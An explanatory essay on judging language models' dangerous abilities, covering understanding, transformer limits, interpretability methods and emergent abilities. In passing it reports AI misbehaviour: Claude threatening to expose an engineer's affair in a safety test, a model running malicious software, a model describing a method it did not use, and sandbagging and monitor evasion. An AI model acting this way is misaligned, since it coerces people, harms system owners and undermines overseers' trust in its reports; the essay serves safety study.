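Other small networks predict well without learning the rule a scientist would hope to find. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that was trained on the orbits of planets and predicted their paths accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. The model had learned a collection of separate rules that worked for predicting orbits but were of little use for anything else.

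A small design choice can determine which rule a network learns. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) varied how many of a planet's past positions a network received. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it learned something like Isaac Newton's account, in which a force changes the planet's motion at each step. Both methods can predict an orbit, but Newton's also applies to many other kinds of motion.

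The doctors' notes therefore show what perfect prediction might require, not what training will produce. This matters for judging danger because a patchwork of rules might be enough to repeat a known attack but not to design a new one. Only evidence about the particular model can show whether it has this limit.

### Harm without understanding

Language models could be harmful even if they understand nothing. Computer viruses and biological viruses understand nothing, and both can cause harm.

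"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, warns that language models can cause harm even if they only predict the next word. Many of the harms it describes arise because people take fluent text to be meaningful. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also cites researchers who showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which extremists could use to fill their recruitment boards. A model can also repeat private information from its training data, and this risk does not depend on anyone finding its text coherent.

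More recent cases involve actions as well as words. A coding model that deletes a database does the same damage whether or not it understands what a database is for. Similarly, whether Claude Mythos 5 understood its malicious software made no difference to the owners of the systems that ran it.

Bender and Koller themselves accept that a system can perform usefully without understanding. They write that if a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as the best systems, that would seem to contradict their thesis. They suggest that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of the thesis could say the same about hacking or virology. But each such reply makes a model's lack of understanding less reassuring, because it adds another task that a model can do without understanding.

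The same is true of goals. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues distinguish beliefs and desires, which can be defined in fairly undemanding terms, from conscious experience, about which they advise much more caution. The undemanding sense is usually enough for safety purposes. If a system keeps trying new ways past an obstacle until it reaches a certain result, its operators have a problem whether or not it feels any desire. In deliberate misuse, the person misusing the system supplies the goal.

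A better argument for safety is that a system without understanding is brittle. It would cope with familiar situations but fail in new ones, so it could not carry out a long attack against defenders who react. This is a serious argument about capability, but Grzankowski and colleagues warn that isolated failures are weak evidence for it, since people also make systematic mistakes without lacking the relevant ability. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Testers have to find out whether a model's failures are like this or would stop it from causing the harm in question.

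### What the arithmetic does limit

Some facts about how language models work do limit their abilities. To produce each token, a transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 sequential rounds of computation per token, however hard the question is. The total computation before the first token of an answer grows at most roughly with the square of the input's length. Computer scientists have proved that some problems need more computation than that, so no such model could solve them for inputs of every length by answering immediately.

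Written reasoning relaxes this limit because each new token brings another pass through all the layers, and a model can write as many tokens as its operators will pay for. On the parity task that GPT-3 failed, a model can write after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Each step then only requires combining the last word written with the next digit. For 1011, the model would write "odd, odd, even, odd".

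A model is still limited in what it can work out without writing anything down, which is useful for oversight. If a plan needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, some trace of the work has to appear in the text, although a monitor might not recognise it. Anthropic's tests of whether its models can reason without writing in effect measure how much this limit constrains them.

A model's memory is also limited. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can take in new information only through its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. Without other software, it cannot retain information from yesterday's conversation or use a page that no longer fits in the window. An agent can keep more information by saving notes to a file and reading them back later. Given unlimited storage and time, a suitable network running in such a loop could in principle carry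 out any algorithm that a computer can.

In practice, errors are a more important limit. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, it would almost never do so. An agent can greatly improve these odds by checking and correcting its own work, so its accuracy on single steps alone doesn't determine what it can finish.

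Splitting text into tokens, which hampered GPT-3's arithmetic, also makes spelling harder. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception more than on thought. A model that can run code can avoid the problem with a one-line program. Anyone who wants to show from a model's design that it could not cause some harm therefore has to consider the whole system, including its tools, its stored notes and the number of tokens it can use.

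## How much can researchers learn about a model's abilities by looking inside it?

A transformer's design sets only loose limits on what a model can do, and the rest depends on the weights it learns in training. A developer can read every weight in its own model and record all of the model's activity on any prompt, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But it is hard to tell from these billions of numbers whether the model can, for example, plan a cyberattack. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by identifying which computations inside a model produce its behaviour.

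### Probes and learned features

The easiest way to test whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones is to use a probe. Researchers collect a few thousand true and false statements, run the model on each, and record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers **x**. They then fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**x** + *b* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts new statements, the layer contains information about truth, or about something that correlated with truth in the examples, such as sentence length.

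A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. It can also miss information that is in the model, as the first simple probes in the Othello study did because researchers had trained them on the wrong categories.

To find concepts that nobody listed in advance, researchers have to divide the network's activity into meaningful parts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a block of units called neurons, which processes the information at each token. Neurons are the obvious parts to study, but for years most researchers thought they were the wrong ones, because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has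 neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the activity in terms of "features", which are far more numerous than neurons but rarely active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used. If *y* is what the neurons output and *ŷ* is the second network's reproduction of it, training minimises

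‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

A larger λ makes the network use fewer features at a time. The largest network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were typically active at a given token. The researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".

### Tracing a computation

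Features become more useful when researchers can see how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues do this one prompt at a time.

1. They swap the model's neurons for the features, which gives a "replacement model". It is a rough copy. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.
2. They add "error nodes" that make up the difference on the chosen prompt, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The outputs now match exactly.
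3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions simply add up. The result is an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections.
4. They prune the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the behaviour it explains, and group similar features by hand.

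The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the original model's activity and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, it would have had no intermediate Texas step to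 replace.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a more surprising example. The graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the rough pathway, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the precise pathway, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

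When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1, but the graph showed the two pathways. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add by one process and learned to give explanations by another, which was imitating explanations in its training data. Examining a model's internals is therefore a more reliable way to learn how it does something than asking it.

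The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They probably could not have predicted that wrong answer if their account of the feature had been badly mistaken.

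Even in this example, the researchers do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. Their method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. They write that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

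### Finding an ability and ruling one out

Lindsey and colleagues also had the model write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". So the model could plan a rhyme in advance.

They found such planning in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned with words for which the second network had no feature. They could not determine which with this method.

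The same difficulty arises with a dangerous ability. Researchers can show that a model has it by finding one mechanism and confirming that it works, but to show that the model lacks it, they need to account for everything that could produce the behaviour on any prompt. Lindsey and colleagues accept this limit on their own work, writing that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the idea that it is dangerous.

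The formula for clean test results gives a sense of how modest. If an inspection has a 25% chance of finding a dangerous mechanism that is there, finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion to about 16%. (The 25% is borrowed from the share of prompts with a satisfying account, and the true chance could be higher or lower.)

Error nodes are one reason the chance of detection is hard to estimate. They stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. They might contain harmless noise or the computation that matters. A concept that rarely comes up in text is especially likely to end up in them, since leaving it out adds little to the average error that training minimises.

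Looking inside a model can still overturn a claim by others that it lacks an ability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models do worse on questions about the subject, so a tester might conclude that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Finding no trace of it would have supported a much weaker claim by the developers, because traces might have remained where nobody looked.

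### Rival explanations and the cost of a proof

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as "one or the other but not both". The networks were small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. The researchers found many circuits within a single network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The usual criteria for a good explanation did not single out one explanation.

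Having rival explanations matters little if they all predict the same behavior on every input. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so anyone can check them all. But two explanations of a language model might make the same predictions for every prompt in a study and different ones for a prompt that an attacker invents later. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. To rule out danger, researchers would need it to do so on unfamiliar prompts too.

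A mathematical proof can cover every prompt. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all of them, even if no one understands how the network works.

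Understanding how a network works makes a shorter proof possible. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can limit the error in each step without checking every combination. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of varying length. The shorter proofs depended on more understanding of the mechanism, but they tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network had. The main obstacle was small deviations with no pattern. These largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that cannot describe them has to assume that they all go in the worst direction.

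A large language model has dozens of layers through which these errors could grow. Checking every input is infeasible, since even four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁰ sequences. Gross and colleagues also had an easy property to prove, because "outputs the largest number" has an exact definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone make a weapon".

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

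In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that people already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and analysed its activity as if it were a brain's.

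In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain damage. For nearly half of the transistors, removal had no effect on any game, and for nearly as many others, it stopped all three. Some removals stopped only one game, but these transistors belong to general circuits, such as ones that add numbers, which the games use differently. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, like cells in the visual system. Their results resembled published neuroscience, but nobody could have used them to work out how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

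AI researchers can record everything in a model and intervene at will, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but this access does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had the same access to a simulated microprocessor, where they could see every transistor's state and remove any part, and their analysis still did not explain how the processor worked.

The difference lies more in the kind of intervention. Removing a part and checking whether a game still starts gives one yes-or-no answer, so all essential parts look alike. Replacing "6 and 9" with "9 and 9" and predicting 1998 is a much more demanding test. Feeding other numbers into the chip's suspected adder and predicting the sums would be the equivalent, and it would have shown that the circuit adds, whichever game was running.

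However, an experimenter has to suspect that a circuit is an adder before trying this. Learned features help because people can often label them from the text that activates them. The analogy with the chip is therefore much closer where researchers lack the right concept than where the concept is one people recognise, such as Texas or a last digit. For example, the networks for modular multiplication looked messy until someone described them in terms of exponents.

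### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as learned features do. Researchers can trace a computation through neurons without a second network, so they don't need error nodes to account for that network's errors.

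The boldest claim came in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

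Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that develop in stages during training, as a tree branch grows. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one treats as a single job.

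His colleagues published firmer numbers in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used each description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still found some individual neurons with genuinely unrelated functions.

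Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

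These findings make understanding the inside of a model look much less hopeless than it did in 2023, but their implications for the whole model are less clear. Researchers can read every transistor in the 6502 chip, since each is a switch, but a list of its 3,510 switches does not explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. A label such as "John" is far more informative than "switch", but a model that plans an attack would combine a great many neurons, most of them with innocent labels, because harmful and harmless writing, such as a poisoner's notes and a chemistry student's essay, use many of the same concepts.

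The part that nobody understands is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2 to 4% is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. By comparison, the 6502 needed 3,510 transistors to run all three games. The leftover poles may not contain anything important, but there are enough of them that they could. Cammarata's percentages also leave out attention, the component that circuit tracing had copied without explaining.

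Averages can be similarly misleading. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, doubling the model's error on those tokens would raise its average error by only about 0.01%. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues measured could therefore hide the complete loss of many rare abilities, including dangerous ones.

Model size matters too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by little-known researchers, reports how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. If these figures hold up, larger models take more work to explain even though they need a smaller share of their neurons. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

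Even a complete set of labels would come from texts that researchers had chosen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the field's original hopes was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages may not predict it on a prompt that an attacker has designed to be unlike those pages.

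The new methods seem most promising for questions about knowledge. If researchers can read the facts stored in a model, they could search it for information on a topic such as enhancing a particular virus. A thorough search that found nothing would be meaningful evidence that the model lacks that information, although an agent with web access can look up facts that its weights do not contain. The methods seem less promising for judging whether a model could use such knowledge over a long project, because that skill depends on how thousands of parts work together.

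### What interpretability can promise

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he hoped researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan. Anthropic said it aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition and by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic a month later. In his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour would give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems, because the tools are imperfect and showing that they have missed nothing is extremely hard. He still thought interpretability was worth doing as one of several imperfect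 defences.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a method that detects most problems still misses some. If a method had an 80% chance of finding a dangerous mechanism, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion to about 4.8%. That is much lower than the 16% calculated earlier, but still far above the 0.1% that a claim about catastrophe might require. If Cammarata's results hold for the leading models, they answer part of Nanda's pessimism, since researchers who can read neurons directly depend less on imperfect features, but those researchers would still need to search everywhere in the model.

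Inspection is more valuable in combination with tests, because the two can fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, where a model with a dangerous ability had a 10% chance of successfully sandbagging, a clean test left a 3.5% chance that the ability was there. An independent inspection with only a 25% chance of finding the ability would reduce this to about 2.6% if it found nothing. An inspection that was especially good at recognising sandbagging would lower it further.

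Researchers can measure the chance of detection by planting something in a model and testing whether an auditor finds it. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning, which greatly narrows the search but works only for behaviour that the fine-tuning introduced. Neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they needed no such training.

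Monitors typically catch a misbehaving AI system by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests indicate that several properties that make this possible are weakening, which the institute gives as a reason for urgency in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Opaque is not the same as dangerous

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these limits and treat a model's opacity as a sign of danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from June 2025, says the "scariest" truth about language models is that their makers don't know exactly why or how they work. One of its examples is a safety test in which Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. That behaviour would be just as concerning if Anthropic could explain every step that led to it.

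Opacity would be evidence of danger only if dangerous models were more opaque than harmless ones. Nobody can fully explain GPT-2 either, and it was too limited to give useful advice on a simple practical problem. Larger models may well be both more capable and harder to explain, but their capability is the reason to worry, so once a tester knows how capable a model is, learning that it is also opaque should not raise the estimate of danger.

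People trust many things without knowing how they work. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. They trust these drugs because of trials, known doses and long records of side effects. Understanding how something works also doesn't make it safe. The nerve agent sarin is deadly even though chemists know very well how it kills.

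Good test results are weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a drug. Unlike an anaesthetic, which has one purpose and a limited range of doses, a language model receives prompts on every subject, sometimes from people trying to make it cause harm. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. Interpretability could partly compensate for these problems, for example by showing whether a model behaves well in a test because it has recognised the test.

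## Can dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers can test and inspect only a model that already exists. To plan safeguards for a larger one, they use smaller models to predict what it will be able to do. But several abilities have seemed to be missing at one size and present at the next, so some researchers doubt that smaller models will always show signs of what a larger one can do. They call such abilities "emergent", though the word has several meanings.

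### What "emergent" means

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts have properties that need their own concepts and laws. A single water molecule, for example, is neither liquid nor frozen. Such properties do not have to appear suddenly as the collection grows.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts, but only a simulation can show that it does. In the Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and the only general way to find out what a starting pattern will become is to run it. David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if it could not be deduced from facts about the parts even in principle, and he thinks consciousness is the one clear case. A language model's abilities are not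 strongly emergent, since anyone with the weights can compute its outputs. They may well be weakly emergent, because nobody knows how to work out everything a network will learn without training it.

Machine learning researchers usually use the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could therefore predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. That does not follow, because something else about the smaller models could still make it predictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists other uses of the word, including for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have.

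The sense of "suddenly" that matters for safety is that earlier evidence did not predict the ability. Developers can prepare for a sharp jump if they expect it, but a gradual rise that nobody measures will still surprise them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that unpredictable abilities are a problem for governance, especially if they include deception.

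### The evidence for jumps

Wei and colleagues collected results from five families of language models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of truthfulness, only the largest Gopher model, with 280 billion weights, did better than guessing, scoring more than 20 percentage points above chance. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed 67 examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and 51 from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

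Wei and colleagues cite a word-meaning benchmark as a case in which greater scale unlocked an ability that had looked out of reach. GPT-3 did badly on it at first, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design, but only at 540 billion weights. However, GPT-3 stopped doing badly once someone improved the prompt, so the jump in PaLM shows only the size at which the standard prompt began to work.

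Size is also a poor guide to when an ability will appear in another family of models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data. So a developer can't assume that a model is safe because it is smaller than the one where a dangerous ability first appeared.

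### When the scoring rule creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

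| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a question requires ten correct tokens in a row, a modest improvement in accuracy per token, from 80% to 95%, raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. A model with 50% accuracy per token would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such questions, and a tester might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

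Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under strict scoring, the models' outputs showed a jump in ability, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in each answer. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also created jumps deliberately. For example, networks that compress and reconstruct images improve smoothly with size, but appear to gain the ability suddenly if a reconstruction counts as a success only when its error is below a chosen cut-off.

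They also found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench jumps on Wei's list appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. This is less striking if most of the tasks used one of those rules anyway.

Published figures for GPT-3 make it possible to try the explanation as a forecast. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the error per token falls as a power of the model's size. If so, the success rate on whole answers obeys

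−ln(success rate) = *k* × *N*⁻ᵃ

where *N* is the number of weights, and *k* and *a* are constants. The two smaller models give *a* ≈ 0.78. Extending the curve to 175 billion weights predicts an accuracy of 72%, which is close to the real 80%.

So the results of two models that nearly always failed would have been enough to predict most of a famous jump. This forecast was made in hindsight, and it could range from about 65% to 79% because the 1% figure it uses is rounded. It also depends on the small models' rare successes, since there would have been no curve to extend if a short test had given the smallest model a score of zero.

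### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the researchers' university, reported that people could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful in the paper, writing that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages but that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

A smooth underlying measure gives a warning only if testers know what to measure. When a model adds two numbers, there is one right answer, and testers can count how many digits the model got right. In a cyberattack, there may be many ways to break into a system, and a failed attempt doesn't show how close it came to working. For a weapon that nobody has built, testers have no right answer to compare with the model's.

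In many cases, harm depends on whether the model completes the whole task. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle still rises sharply, and a long chain of reasoning is like a series of hurdles. An attacker who needs ten steps to work in a row may gain nothing from completing nine. Changing the scoring rule improves the forecast without making the attack less sudden for the victim.

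Some jumps also remain under smooth measures. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval task that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that every jump is an artifact of measurement. The layer limit may matter less for large models, since written reasoning relaxes it, as described earlier.

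### Flat curves that were not flat

A curve can also look flat because the testers used the wrong prompt. In Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench task, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, then says whether the last person is truthful. With a standard prompt of worked examples, PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When the examples showed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose smoothly with size, from about 45% to about 100%. Step-by-step examples also turned flat curves into much steeper ones on several other hard BIG-Bench tasks.

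Extending the flat curve would have led someone to predict that even larger models would keep guessing, but the largest PaLM could already do the task almost perfectly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the curve with ordinary prompts is fairly flat. Many dangerous tasks that models fail today fit that description. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence about larger models until testers have tried hard to make it rise.

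Tests on small models may not show which techniques will work on larger ones, either. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems, prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning began to beat ordinary prompts only in models with about 100 billion weights. A tester who tried the technique on a much smaller model could reasonably have abandoned it.

### Sudden learning in a single training run

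Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model trains. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of those problems right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed jump "grokking". A tester who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

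The modular-addition network described earlier also grokked. Nanda and colleagues found that its circular algorithm had been forming gradually before its accuracy on new problems rose sharply. They could measure this progress only because they had already worked out which algorithm to look for, so the measurement would not have helped anyone who didn't yet know what the network would learn.

Grokking depends on fairly special conditions. Power and colleagues saw it when the training data was barely sufficient. With more data, performance on new problems improved along with performance on the training problems. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that fewer network sizes grok consistently as the modulus gets larger. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested grokked in all ten training runs.

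It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of them see each piece of text only about once, so they do not train for long on text they have already memorised. However, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in pre-training for five kinds of grammatical rule.

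Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in small Pythia language models. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with each run starting from different random weights. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten runs learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes. At the smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the others learned it at very different times.

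Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, these copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The researchers then transplanted the patterns of 16 attention heads (units of the attention component) from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it. This recovered most of the ability. The earlier copy had been missing only a small piece, but it could not do the task without it.

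These models are tiny, and each task required a single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. A strict scoring rule can't easily explain those jumps, but the models in that study were also small.

Jumps like these can occur even while a model's average prediction error falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that predicting text consists of many separate skills. If a model learns thousands of them, each abruptly but at a different moment, the individual jumps aren't visible in the average.

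### The luck of the starting weights

Most graphs of ability against size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random sets of starting weights to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some networks did well and others failed almost completely. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A graph of one run at each size could therefore show either smooth or sudden improvement, depending on the starting weights.

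Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took an already trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further in 80 separate runs on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the results again split into two clusters, and they stayed split under a continuous measure. All the runs of a 1.5-billion-weight version did about as well as guessing or better.

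The two clusters in this experiment mostly reflect whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge. It also suggests that the 51 MMLU subjects on Wei's list are not independent examples of emergence, since a model that cannot handle multiple-choice questions will fail in every subject.

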